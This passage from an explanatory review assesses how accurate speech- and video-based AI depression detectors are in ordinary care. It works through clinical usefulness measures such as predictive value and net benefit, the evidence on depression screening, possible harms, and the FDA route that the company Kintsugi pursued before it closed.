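Cleaning up the sound is less reliable. When Jouaiti and Ma removed background noise from the stuttering corpus, a classifier using only silence became much worse at identifying the recording site (F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.66), but one using full recordings did as well as before. In a corpus of people with slurred speech, they also set all recordings to the same loudness, and a classifier could still distinguish patients from controls using silence alone, with an F1 of 0.92.

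Developers can also add artificial noise and echo to the training recordings, so that a model learns not to depend on a clean signal. The German researchers recommend this but did not try it. It should help with the kinds of noise developers think of, provided they add the same noise to recordings of patients and healthy people.

Retraining on recordings from the new setting makes the largest difference. When Zheng and colleagues retrained the Hainan network on MODMA, its AUROC on that dataset rose from 0.586 to 0.804. In the 2020 study by Huang and colleagues, adapting laboratory-trained models raised balanced accuracy on everyday recordings by a relative 17%, which would turn 60% into about 70%. But retraining needs labeled recordings from patients, and a clinic might have to collect new ones whenever its patients' phones changed.

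Recording at two or more sites from the start would reveal some of these problems earlier. The German team chose its features using only the Aachen data, where shimmer looked like a good sign of depression, and they could not have known from those data that its link to depression would reverse in Oldenburg.

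## How accurate are these systems in ordinary care?

A clinic's patients can differ from a benchmark's participants in age, diagnosis, language and the type of phone they use, all at once. A few studies have tested depression detection under conditions close to ordinary care, and their results are well below the best benchmark scores.

### Telephone interviews with patients and former patients

In 2024, Bauer and colleagues published one of the most demanding tests. Their 550 recordings came from a trial of online aftercare for people treated for depression at ten German inpatient clinics. Between 2013 and 2015, interviewers phoned 267 patients during their hospital stay and up to a year afterwards. A structured clinical interview, the SCID, established whether the patient had major depression at the time of each recording, and 28% of the recordings came from patients who did. Everyone had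 been depressed within the six months before joining the trial, so the model had to judge whether they still were. About 42% also had another disorder, such as panic disorder or social anxiety.

The model used only the sound of the patient's voice. A version of Wav2Vec 2.0 trained to recognize emotion converted the speech into numbers, and a simple classifier labeled each recording. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. Balanced accuracy averaged 66%, ranging from 59% to 75% across the ten test groups. The researchers also compared three ordinary depression scales with the same diagnoses. The QIDS-C in the table is a short, clinician-rated symptom scale.

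| Method | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech model | 66% | 70% | 62% |
| Hamilton scale, above 7 | 73% | 83% | 62% |
| QIDS-C, above 5 | 74% | 87% | 61% |
| PHQ-9, above 9 | 73% | 66% | 80% |

The two clinician-rated scales may have had an advantage if the same interviewer also made the diagnosis, but the self-reported PHQ-9 did about as well. Bauer and colleagues cite a proposed minimum of 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity for identifying cases, and conclude that their speech model falls short. None of the three scales met both minimums either, so these patients were hard to classify with any of the methods compared.

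The model flagged the youngest and oldest patients too readily. Sensitivity was 92% at ages 18 to 29 and 88% at 60 and over, but specificity was only 48% and 50%. In the middle age groups, sensitivity ranged from 65% to 70% and specificity from 62% to 65%. This age pattern is uncertain because the youngest group had only 45 recordings and the oldest 38. If 28% of those were from depressed patients, each group's sensitivity is based on only about a dozen recordings.

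### Adding speech to a questionnaire

A speech model could be useful even if it is less accurate than a questionnaire, as long as it makes different mistakes. Bauer and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on the answers to each scale, with and without the speech model's output. Adding speech raised balanced accuracy from 72% to 73% for the Hamilton scale and from 75% to 76% for the QIDS-C, but accuracy stayed at 73% for the PHQ-9.

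If the two kinds of mistakes were unrelated, the gain should have been larger. Suppose the scores of depressed and non-depressed people follow bell curves of equal width, and let z be half the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A balanced accuracy of 66% then corresponds to a z of 0.41, and 73% to a z of 0.61. Combining two unrelated sources gives

z = √(0.41² + 0.61²) ≈ 0.74,

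which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 77%. The actual result of 73% suggests that the voice mostly repeated what patients had already reported on the form. Results varied a good deal between the ten test groups, so the study could have missed a gain of two or three points.

*Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026), which tested Aachen's models in Oldenburg, found much the same. Adding speech to the BDI raised the AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.83. The combined model identified 14 of the 20 patients, three more than the BDI alone, but also flagged 3 of the 19 healthy people, while the BDI alone flagged none. Menne and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the speech analysis company ki:elements, describe this as a better balance between sensitivity and specificity. Lowering the BDI cutoff might have had the same effect. When they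 corrected the speech features for age and education, the combined AUROC fell to 0.76, below that of the BDI alone.

Both studies compared speech with questionnaires that patients had agreed to fill in. Neither looked separately at patients who hide their symptoms on a form, for whom a voice test would be most valuable.

### Calls to a health insurer

Karlin and colleagues tested Ellipsis Health's model on calls between members of Highmark Health, a large US insurer, and the case managers who help them with their care. The 2,007 calls took place from 2019 to 2023 and involved 46 case managers and members in 44 states. During each call, the case manager read the PHQ-9 aloud and recorded the answers. Annotators found these passages so that Ellipsis could cover them with noise in the audio and delete them from the transcripts. The model then estimated the PHQ-8 score from the rest of the conversation.

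Ellipsis tuned its model on 1,336 of the calls and submitted predictions for the other 671 before receiving the PHQ-8 scores for those calls. The AUROC for detecting a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more was 0.81. At the model threshold where sensitivity and specificity were equal, both were 72%. This is a good result for ordinary conversations, especially since 53% of the members had mild or moderate scores (5 to 14), where a small error can put a person on the wrong side of the cutoff of 10.

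The model's language component also analyzed the case manager's words. Case managers heard the questionnaire answers during the call, and may well have responded to a high score by asking about therapy or medication. The model could then have used their reactions, much as models trained on DAIC-WOZ use Ellie's follow-up questions. According to the paper, errors in separating the speakers also affected the removal of the questionnaire, so some answers may have remained in the recordings.

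About 56% of the members scored 10 or more, and 84% of the test calls were with behavioral health case managers, so most of the members were not the people a screening program tries to find. The other 110 calls, with case managers for medical or surgical problems, are closer to screening. On those calls, the concordance between predicted and actual scores was lower (0.46 against 0.55) and the average error was larger (4.4 points against 4.0).

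In 42 calls, the model and the questionnaire differed by at least two severity categories. Five licensed therapists listened to these calls without seeing the questionnaire and agreed with the model twice as often as with the questionnaire. Karlin and colleagues suggest that some members had under- or overreported their symptoms. This is possible, but the therapists' ratings were based on the same conversations as the model's, so both could have been wrong in the same way. The therapists also reviewed none of the calls in which the model and the questionnaire agreed, where both could have been wrong. Karlin and colleagues were affiliated with Highmark and Ellipsis.

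### Kintsugi's online volunteers

Kintsugi's journal validation used a far larger sample, but it consisted of volunteers. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and spoke into their own devices for at least 25 seconds in answer to "How was your day?" The model was trained on 10,442 people and tested on another 4,456. It predicted whether a person scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and no clinician interviewed the participants.

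For each person, the model either detected signs of depression, did not detect them, or recommended further evaluation. It recommended further evaluation for 920 people, about a fifth of the test group. The reported sensitivity of 71.3% and specificity of 73.5% exclude these people. The published figures imply that the model classified roughly 2,560 of the other 3,536 correctly, an accuracy of 72%. Deciding the uncertain cases by coin flip would have given an accuracy of about 68% for the whole group. The paper doesn't describe a separate group for choosing the boundaries of the uncertain range, so the researchers may have set them using the test group.

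The supplement by Mazur and colleagues suggests that the uncertain cases ranged widely in symptom severity and were not just people with borderline symptoms. The uncertain cases had an average PHQ-9 score of 9.7, the same as the whole test group, and their scores were spread almost as widely (a standard deviation of 6.1 against 6.7). Many must therefore have had either very few symptoms or severe ones. Half of the missed cases scored 13 or higher, so they were not all borderline either.

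Of 21,472 eligible participants, 6,574 (31%) had audio files that the study could not use. With the uncertain cases also excluded, about 55 of every 100 eligible people would get a definite answer, and about 40 would get a correct one. A clinic should lose fewer recordings because it could ask patients to record again.

Sensitivity was 74% for women and 59% for men, while specificity was 69% for women and 84% for men. Balanced accuracy was about 71.5% for both. The model distinguished depressed from non-depressed people equally well in both sexes, but tended to give men lower scores, so a single cutoff missed more of those with depression. In the German interviews, sensitivity was also higher for women (73% against 67%) and specificity was lower (57% against 68%). One of the inputs to Kintsugi's model is an embedding designed to tell speakers apart, which may make it easy for the model to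 detect a speaker's sex.

Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned shares in it, and the US National Science Foundation funded the study. *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, Kintsugi's presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a later test that came closer to what a clinic needs, a prospective, double-blind study that compared the model with the SCID. The presentation gives no sensitivity or specificity from that study. It mentions an indeterminate rate of 35%, compared with 20% in the journal paper, and argues that a test with definite results for the other 65% would still greatly increase screening.

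### Systems that use video

Aiberry, another US company, analyzes video as well as sound and words. Its system interviews people through a chatbot and estimates how severe their depression is. UT Austin News' *AI App Proves Equal to Standard Mental Health Questionnaires in Assessing Depression* (2024) reported that the system was as good as the questionnaires in common use. In the underlying study, by Weisenburger, Mullarkey, Labrada and others (2024), the system's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with self-reported scores.

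The study also reports that 90% of predictions matched either the patient's self-report or, when those two differed, a clinical expert's opinion. This measure favors the model because the expert's opinion counts only when the prediction and the self-report differ, so it can raise the score but not lower it. If a patient hid their symptoms both on the form and from the chatbot, the prediction would still count as correct. The participants also volunteered, so they may have been unusually comfortable with AI.

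Aiberry also registered a multicenter study to validate its system on a diverse group of patients. The registry lists the study as terminated, which means it stopped early.

*The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in Spain that would record voice and speech during medical interviews to support diagnosis and follow patients over time. The protocol appeared in September 2026, and the study has no results yet.

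### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

Other video studies report higher accuracy, but they recruited people who were easier to tell apart. In *A novel approach to depression detection using POV glasses*, Kayış, Çelik and colleagues (2025) had a clinician in Türkiye wear glasses with a built-in camera and microphone during interviews. A classifier using the patients' gaze, smiles, blinks, head movements and speech timing was correct for 84.7% of 85 people, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 78%.

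The 44 patients had major depression and a BDI score of at least 20, and the 41 volunteers had no history of mental illness and scored below the clinical threshold. The study excluded people who were taking or had recently taken psychiatric medication. Its sample therefore included no patients with mild depression, few if any who were recovering on antidepressants, and no people without depression who had another psychiatric illness. *Deep learning based detection of depression*, which tested a system that uses video, sound and text, also compared 152 patients with 118 healthy controls.

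A hypothetical example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a model gives healthy people an average score of 0, people with mild symptoms but no diagnosis 0.8, people with mild depression 1.2, and people with severe depression 2. Within each group, the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the AUROC for three samples, with equal numbers from each group.

| Non-depressed people in the sample | Depressed people in the sample | AUROC |
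|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Severe | 0.92 |
| Healthy and mild symptoms | Mild and severe | 0.78 |
| Mild symptoms only | Mild and severe | 0.71 |

All three rows use the same model. The first row resembles a study of clear cases and healthy volunteers, while the last is closer to a clinic that follows people after treatment. Comorbid illness makes the task even harder, because anxiety or exhaustion can change how a person speaks and moves, as depression does.

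Results from real patients fit this explanation. The earlier speech studies that Bauer and colleagues list had best balanced accuracies of 67% to 91%. In studies of patients during or after treatment, the best figures were only 67% to 77%, though those studies had between 8 and 35 participants. The PHQ-9 was also less accurate than usual in the German interviews. Its balanced accuracy was 73%, whereas Mazur and colleagues cite a sensitivity and specificity of 88%. As with the BDI in Oldenburg, much of that drop probably occurred because these patients were hard to classify. Their average PHQ-9 score was 7.8, not far below the cutoff.

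Some studies have included people with minor depression. *Detection of Minor and Major Depression through Voice as a Biomarker* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2021) studied 93 people, of whom 33 were not depressed, 26 had minor depression and 34 had major depression. Its best model had an AUROC of only 0.66.

*Multimodal behavioral phenotyping for depressive-spectrum classification and severity estimation* (Chen and Huang, 2026) compared three groups of 62 people in Suzhou, China: one with major depression, one with symptoms below the threshold for a diagnosis, and one healthy. The participants did tasks in a laboratory while the researchers recorded their eye movements, faces and words. A basic model correctly identified 96% of the people with major depression and 93% of the healthy group, but only 59% of those with subthreshold symptoms.

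A more elaborate version raised overall accuracy to nearly 90%, and most of the remaining errors still involved the subthreshold group. Even this design made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. The middle half of each of the three groups had Hamilton scores of 1 to 3, 9 to 12, and 18 to 21, respectively, so relatively few people fell between the groups. Chen and Huang also tested the model only on people recruited and recorded in the same way as those in its training data.

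### Comparing the results

The table puts the main results on a common scale. For Kintsugi, it leaves out the uncertain cases.

| Study | People tested | Inputs | Label | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer and colleagues | 267 current and former inpatients | Voice | SCID | 66% |
| Karlin and colleagues | 671 insurance members | Voice and words | PHQ-8 | 72% |
| Mazur and colleagues | 3,536 online volunteers | Voice | PHQ-9 | 72% |
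| Menne and colleagues | 20 patients, 19 healthy people | Voice and words | Clinician's diagnosis | 63% |
| Kayış and colleagues | 44 patients, 41 healthy people | Video and speech timing | SCID | 84% |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the people and labels differ as well as the technology. The 72% for the Ellipsis model, for instance, measures agreement with a questionnaire. If the questionnaire is right about 85% of people and its errors are unrelated to the model's, the model's expected accuracy against a diagnosis is only about 65%, close to the result from the German interviews.

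Comparisons within a study are more reliable because every method is tested on the same people and against the same label. In both studies that compared speech with a depression scale, the scale did better. The highest figure in the table comes from a small study of clear cases, so it is weak evidence that video improves accuracy. Results can also fall below 63%. Sha and colleagues' models performed near chance on specialty clinic patients reading a text aloud, although these models used simpler methods.

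To rank these systems fairly, researchers would need to test several of them on the same interviews, with a structured diagnosis for every patient. Part of this is already possible because Bauer and colleagues have published their code and Kintsugi later released an open model, the one whose AUROC in pregnancy depended on the questionnaire. Even with a fair ranking, how useful a system is for screening would also depend on how common depression is among the people screened.

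## Would accuracy at this level help patients?

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test performs on people whose condition is already known. A clinician with a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to be depressed. This probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of the people tested who are depressed.

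The test correctly flags a share of the group equal to sensitivity × prevalence, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Therefore

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed. A test with 71% sensitivity and 74% specificity, about what Kintsugi reported for its voice model, flags 71 people correctly and 234 wrongly. Only 23% of the 305 flagged people are depressed.

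The obvious alternative is the PHQ-9. *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), reports that across 47 studies with 11,234 people, a score of 10 or more had 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity against a semistructured diagnostic interview. The PHQ-2, the first two questions of the PHQ-9 (on loss of interest and low mood), had 91% sensitivity and 67% specificity at a cutoff of 2. The table applies these figures to 1,000 people at two levels of prevalence.

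| Test | Depressed people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice model | 100 | 71 | 234 | 29 | 23% |
| PHQ-9 | 100 | 85 | 135 | 15 | 39% |
| PHQ-2 | 100 | 91 | 297 | 9 | 23% |
| Voice model | 300 | 213 | 182 | 87 | 54% |
| PHQ-9 | 300 | 255 | 105 | 45 | 71% |
| PHQ-2 | 300 | 273 | 231 | 27 | 54% |

A positive result from the voice model means about as much as a positive result from two spoken questions, but the voice model misses three times as many depressed people.

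Even this comparison overstates the voice model's accuracy, because Kintsugi measured it against the PHQ-9 rather than a diagnosis. If the model's errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's, its sensitivity against a diagnostic interview is about 64% and its specificity about 67%. At 10% prevalence, its PPV then falls to 18%.

Wiley and colleagues treat the PHQ-9's accuracy as the level a voice test would have to approach to be useful in screening. Their own model for pregnant women did no better than chance. Its PPV would be 12.2% where 12% of the population is depressed and 30.5% where 30% is, so a positive result would barely change a clinician's estimate of whether a patient is depressed.

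### Calibration and net benefit

Many models produce a probability instead of a yes or no. A model is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 20% probability, about 20% are depressed. A model that is well calibrated in one population can be poorly calibrated in another, because its probabilities reflect the prevalence in its training data. If 50% is the correct probability for a participant in DAIC-WOZ, where 30% are depressed, the correct probability for a similar patient in a clinic where 10% are depressed is about 21%, even if depressed and non-depressed people speak the same way in both places.

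Net benefit goes a step further and weighs the cases a test finds against its false alarms:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of people tested, and t is the lowest probability of depression at which a further assessment seems worthwhile. A clinician who would assess five people to find one case has a t of 20%, so each false positive offsets a quarter of a true positive.

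In the example with 100 depressed people, the voice model's net benefit at this threshold is 0.071 − 0.234 × 0.25 = 0.0125. That is equivalent to finding 12.5 cases per 1,000 people without any false alarms. The PHQ-9's net benefit is 0.051, about four times as much. Assessing nobody has a net benefit of 0 and assessing everybody has one of −0.125, so the voice model is better than either. But the model's PPV is 23%, and if the clinician's threshold rises above that, the model's net benefit becomes negative and the clinic would do better without it.

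*Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) is one of the few studies to compute both measures. Its data come from DAIC-WOZ, so the "patients" in the title are research participants. The model combined sound, transcripts and summary features, and had an AUROC of 0.88 on the 47 test interviews. Its reported calibration error was 0.04, meaning that predicted and observed rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average. But 47 people are too few to establish this, because in a group of nine people with a true rate of 30%, chance alone moves the observed rate by about 12 points on average.

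The study also reports a higher net benefit than referring everyone or referring no one. Its precision and sensitivity imply that the model found 8 of the 14 depressed participants and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 33. With a t of 20%, the model's net benefit is 0.154, compared with 0.122 for referring everyone. Two more missed cases would have erased this advantage. The model found all 7 depressed men but only 1 of the 7 depressed women, so female patients would have benefited little if a clinic had relied on it.

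The model's net benefit was highest at low thresholds, as it would be for any useful test, because false alarms count for little there. Referring everyone does nearly as well at those thresholds, so the result gives little support to the study's suggestion that the model may be especially valuable for early detection. A comparison with a questionnaire would be more relevant, but DAIC-WOZ can't be used for this because its depression labels are based on scores from a questionnaire, the PHQ-8, which would therefore get a perfect score.

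### When a weaker test could still help

A passive tool, which analyzes speech people produce anyway, could reach people who never complete a questionnaire, but its wider reach would have to make up for its lower sensitivity. If 60 of 100 depressed patients fill in the PHQ-9, the questionnaire finds 51 of them. The voice model would need usable results from at least 72 to find as many. In Kintsugi's study, only about 55 of every 100 eligible people got a definite answer.

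The model would also have to work on people who avoid questionnaires. Studies that use questionnaire scores as labels can't test this, because all their participants completed the questionnaire. And people who avoid questionnaires would have to accept both the recording and an assessment afterwards. Someone who leaves a form blank because they don't want to discuss their mood may not want either.

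The voice model could also be used as a filter, so that only the people it flags fill in a questionnaire. Zheng and colleagues suggest that very short recordings could make large-scale screening practical in schools and community clinics, as a supplement to a doctor's diagnosis. In the example above, 305 people instead of 1,000 would fill in the PHQ-9. If the two tests make unrelated errors, together they correctly flag 60 people and wrongly flag 35, a PPV of 63%. But they miss 40 depressed people, compared with 15 if everyone fills in the PHQ-9.

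Lowering the model's cutoff would reduce the number of depressed people missed at the first step, but it would also eliminate most of the savings. If the scores of depressed and non-depressed people follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches 95% of depressed people would send about 700 of the 1,000 on to the questionnaire. A filter therefore makes sense only if questionnaires are expensive or hard to deliver, and a form that takes a few minutes on a phone is neither. The PHQ-2 is also already available as a filter.

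The most promising use may be to prompt clinicians to ask about mood. Asking takes little time, so even a 23% chance of depression can justify it. This helps only if clinicians would not have asked anyway, act on the prompt, and do not take a negative result as a reason to stop asking.

Evidence is mixed on how often clinicians need such a prompt. The USPSTF cites an estimate that only half of patients with major depression are identified, but *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)*, an English study, cites evidence that general practitioners are good at recognizing moderate to severe depression. It also describes a World Health Organization study in 15 cities in which patients with unrecognized depression had milder symptoms at the start and did no worse later than those whose depression was recognized. If that still holds, many of the additional cases found through a prompt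 would be people with less to gain from detection. A physician commenting on McMaster PLUS, a service that rates new research for clinicians, says that patients often share their thoughts only with a doctor they know well and that seeing the same doctor each time is becoming less common, which is a reason to have a prompt.

### Does screening improve health?

All of these uses assume that finding depression improves health, and national advisory bodies disagree about whether screening does. The USPSTF recommends screening all adults, with a B grade based on moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. Most US insurers must cover services with an A or B grade without a copay, as AcademyHealth (2026) explains in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*.

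The USPSTF's review found 17 screening trials with 18,437 participants, 93% of them women. Eight trials reported how many participants had depression or significant symptoms after about six months, and the screening programs reduced the odds of this outcome by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.73). If 20% of the comparison group had this outcome, about 13% of the screened group would. But the average change in symptom scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

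Critics object that most of these trials did not test screening by itself. Only four had an unscreened comparison group. In the others, everyone was screened, but only clinicians in the intervention group received the results. Most of the programs in the pooled result also included extra support, such as care managers. In *There are no randomized controlled trials that support the United States Preventive...*, Thombs, Ziegelstein and colleagues (2014) had similarly argued that the evidence for an earlier version of the recommendation came from programs for patients whom clinicians had already identified as depressed.

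*Screening for depression in children and adolescents in primary care* sets out the critics' three requirements for a screening trial. Researchers must randomize people before screening them, exclude anyone with a known diagnosis or current treatment, and make similar care available to both groups. Otherwise, the effect of better treatment can be mistaken for a benefit of detection.

In *Depression in Adults (Update)*, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025) recommends against screening all adults with a questionnaire and a cutoff. It wants clinicians to ask about well-being and stay alert for symptoms instead. Its review found three trials that isolated the effect of screening. The participants were US adults with a recent acute coronary syndrome, British adults seeing a doctor about osteoarthritis, and Chinese mothers two months after giving birth, according to the task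 force's summary for clinicians. One trial showed that screening probably has little or no effect on symptoms or quality of life, and the results of the other two were very uncertain.

This is limited evidence for a recommendation that the Canadian panel calls strong, and heart patients may not respond to screening as other adults do. Part of the panel's reasoning is that it does not want to divert scarce mental health care from people already known to need it unless screening has a demonstrated benefit. British guidance also advises staying alert for depression rather than screening the population, partly because false positives outnumber true positives.

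The two sides are partly answering different questions. The US trials are good evidence that a program combining screening with organized care can help. The Canadian review evaluates what detection adds when care stays the same, which is closer to the situation of a clinic that buys a voice model and changes nothing else.

A rough calculation suggests that detection alone may help few patients. Suppose clinicians have already identified about half of the 100 depressed people in the example. The voice model flags about 36 of the other 50. If 60% of those start treatment, and treatment raises their chance of recovery by 15 percentage points, about three more people recover. With the PHQ-9, about four more recover, so its main advantage is 99 fewer false alarms. Under these assumptions, a large increase in the share of people who start treatment would help patients more than replacing the voice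 model with the PHQ-9.

Effects this small are very hard to detect in a trial. If three more recoveries per 1,000 people lowered the rate of depression at follow-up from 10% to 9.7%, a trial would need more than 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An odds ratio of 0.60 would correspond to a drop from 10% to about 6%. Detecting depression is unlikely to achieve that on its own, so the extra care in the US trials probably accounts for much of their effect.

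### Trials of automated detection

In 2024, Liu and colleagues called for clinical trials to test whether tools that support diagnosis are useful in practice. A PubMed search of publications from 2024 onward found no randomized trial in which an automated detector of depression from speech, video or phone data changed diagnosis, treatment or symptoms. The search may have missed a trial, but none of the studies described so far comes close to being one, because they all measure whether a model's output matches a label.

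The nearest relevant trial, *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening*, used a questionnaire. German researchers recruited adults without a depression diagnosis who scored 10 or more on an online PHQ-9 (1,178 people, according to Sikorski's dissertation on the trial) and randomly assigned them to receive no feedback, standard feedback or individually tailored feedback. Six months later, depression severity did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial avoided the enormous sample calculated above by randomizing only people who had screened positive. Its result is discouraging for apps that would only notify users of depression detected in their voice, since notification made little difference even with a more accurate test.

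*A mobile-based randomized controlled trial on the feasibility and effectiveness of screening* (Zandbergen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that will test repeated screening. Two groups in Rotterdam will complete the PHQ-9 on their phones every four weeks for a year, and a third group will not. A trial of a voice model could use the same design and add a fourth group that submits voice recordings instead of the questionnaire.

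### Harms

The simplest harm is a false alarm, which can cause worry and stigma and use up appointments. How serious it is depends on what happens next. The Canadian panel estimates that screening 100 people with the PHQ-9 produces 13 false positives and 9 true ones. Its draft described a false positive as someone sent for a psychiatric evaluation that finds no depression. One external reviewer objected that the vast majority of patients in Canadian primary care would not be sent for that evaluation (Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, 2025). For many people, a false alarm may therefore lead only to a short conversation with their doctor.

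If the conversation ends with an unnecessary prescription, the potential harm is greater. The USPSTF reports that 0.7% of adults taking newer antidepressants attempted suicide, compared with 0.3% of those taking a placebo. The absolute increase is small, but a person without depression would take on that risk without the benefit of treating depression. Only one of the 17 trials the USPSTF reviewed directly evaluated the harms of screening. It included 462 women who had recently given birth and reported no adverse events. The other trials showed no pattern of screening making people worse.

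Passive tools could produce many more false alarms because they can run on every call or visit. At a specificity of 74%, four tests with independent errors would flag 70% of non-depressed people at least once. If the model made the same errors every time, the figure would stay at 26%. The real figure would fall somewhere between, since a person's usual way of speaking changes little between calls and some errors would therefore repeat.

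Missed cases are harmful if a negative result reassures a clinician who would otherwise have asked about depression. A voice score also lacks information that a completed PHQ-9 provides, such as which symptoms a person has and whether they think about death or self-harm. Wiley and colleagues note that a deployed system would need a separate way to manage suicide risk. They also found that the distribution of Kintsugi's scores looked the same whether the model was ranking people fairly well or no better than chance. A clinic could therefore keep missing cases without seeing anything unusual in the scores.

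Disclosure is another risk, because the organizations that record the most speech are often not clinics. Karlin and colleagues tested their model on calls to a health insurer's case managers. In *Development of an objective early detection model for depressive symptoms*, Japanese researchers used recordings of call center operators' conversations with customers to predict the operators' depressive symptoms. Of the 240 operators approached, 65 answered the survey, and all participants gave written consent.

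An employer or insurer that already holds recordings of a person could run such a model without asking them anything, so the person could not protect their privacy by declining to answer. At 10% prevalence, about three-quarters of the people flagged would not be depressed, and they might never learn that they had a score to dispute. Neither study reports that anyone lost a job or insurance because of a score.

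## What has kept products out of clinics?

By November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. At a public meeting that month, an agency official gave examples of authorized digital diagnostics for mental health, none of them for depression. The examples were computerized attention tests that help assess ADHD and software that helps diagnose autism in children.

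### What a regulator asks of a diagnostic aid

A developer first has to state the device's intended use: what it detects, in which patients, and who acts on the result. In the transcript of FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), assistant director Jay Gupta explains that a device may help with a first diagnosis, track symptoms in someone already diagnosed, or predict later events such as a relapse. The clinical test has to match the chosen use, so a study of whether a device can tell patients from volunteers can't support a monitoring product.

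BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of a trial registry entry, includes a typical statement of intended use, written by the voice-screening company Kintsugi. The device was to screen patients aged 22 and older for voice signals consistent with a current moderate to severe depressive episode. Only providers licensed to screen for depression would use it, and it would not replace a full evaluation. This intended use largely determines the study design. The participants should resemble adults in places that screen for depression, and the reference standard has to establish a current episode, which a questionnaire can't do.

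The FDA also wants evidence from the conditions in which people will use the device. Its staff told the meeting that developers test many AI devices mainly on stored data or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments." In a prospective study, the developer fixes the model and the cutoff before recruiting new participants, which rules out most ways of inflating a benchmark score. Gupta added that reviewers may ask why an algorithm combines several sources of data. A company selling a multimodal detector would have to justify using audio and video, which added little on E-DAIC.

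Changes made after authorization also need regulating, because retraining can turn an authorized model into a different device. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The developer submits a plan that describes each change, how it will be tested, and its benefits and risks. The plan could in principle cover the recalibration that depression models seem to need at each new clinic, but the developer would have to specify the method before knowing how the new clinic's patients differ.

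Most new devices in the US reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already sold. A depression detector has no such predecessor, so it would probably take the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device category and sets special controls for it, such as clinical testing and a plan for monitoring performance after launch. The FDA did this for aids for diagnosing autism in 2021 after reviewing Canvas Dx. The first company therefore pays to establish what evidence is adequate, and its competitors can follow more cheaply.

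### Kintsugi's seven years

Kintsugi, founded in Berkeley, California, in 2019, tried to be the first for depression. Its slides list one hour-long meeting with the FDA each year from 2022 to 2025. The first two were mostly about the reference standard, the third about minimum sensitivity and specificity, and the fourth about clinical usefulness and how people would use the device.

A pilot study of 500 people began in March 2024, according to BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*. The pivotal study, meant to support the application, began a year later. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes a plan to recruit up to 1,000 English-speaking adults in the US and compare the device's output with a SCID diagnosis, a stricter standard than the PHQ-9 scores used in the company's published validation.

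The sample still differed from the patients in a primary care waiting room. Participants had to report some disruption to their daily lives, such as missed appointments or trouble concentrating, which probably raised the share who were depressed. The study also excluded heavy smokers and anyone who had ever had a stroke, dementia or a traumatic brain injury. Heavy smoking and these conditions can alter speech, and a clinic that screened everyone would often see patients with them.

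Grace Chang, Kintsugi's founder, told the FDA meeting that the SCID is itself a shaky standard. Chang put the agreement between clinicians at a kappa of 0.28, so that even a perfect model would reach only about 75% sensitivity and specificity. The arithmetic is sound. Suppose half the people are depressed, and every interview has the same sensitivity and specificity, s, with unrelated errors. The agreement between two interviews is then

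kappa = (2s − 1)²

At a kappa of 0.28, a model that was always right would match a single interview about 76% of the time. But that kappa comes from the DSM-5 field trials, in which clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way, without the SCID's fixed questions. Clinicians usually agree more when they use structured interviews. At a kappa of 0.7, a model that was always right would match about 92% of the time, so a real model could still fall well short of that limit.

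Kintsugi announced on February 11, 2026, that it was closing (AI Directory, 2026). In the closing statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang wrote that the company had spent $30 million and blamed timing, luck and a "distressed market." Nico, in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed startups, counts $28 million raised and reports Chang as saying that more than $16 million went on the FDA process, which needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. The $16 million presumably includes the studies and the staff who ran them.

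### Refused, delayed or never filed?

Accounts conflict on whether Kintsugi ever filed its FDA application. An undated awards entry on Digital Health Hub describes the application as "pending." The official minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), call it "upcoming" in November 2025. *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026), published in The Verge, reports that the company ran out of money while "waiting for its final submission," and that federal government shutdowns had slowed the process. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, says Kintsugi never got to file.

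None of these accounts mentions an FDA refusal. The FDA publishes the De Novo requests it grants but normally not those it is reviewing or has declined, so its public records can't show whether Kintsugi filed a request or had one declined. Most likely, Kintsugi never filed a complete application and used "pending" loosely to describe its talks with the agency.

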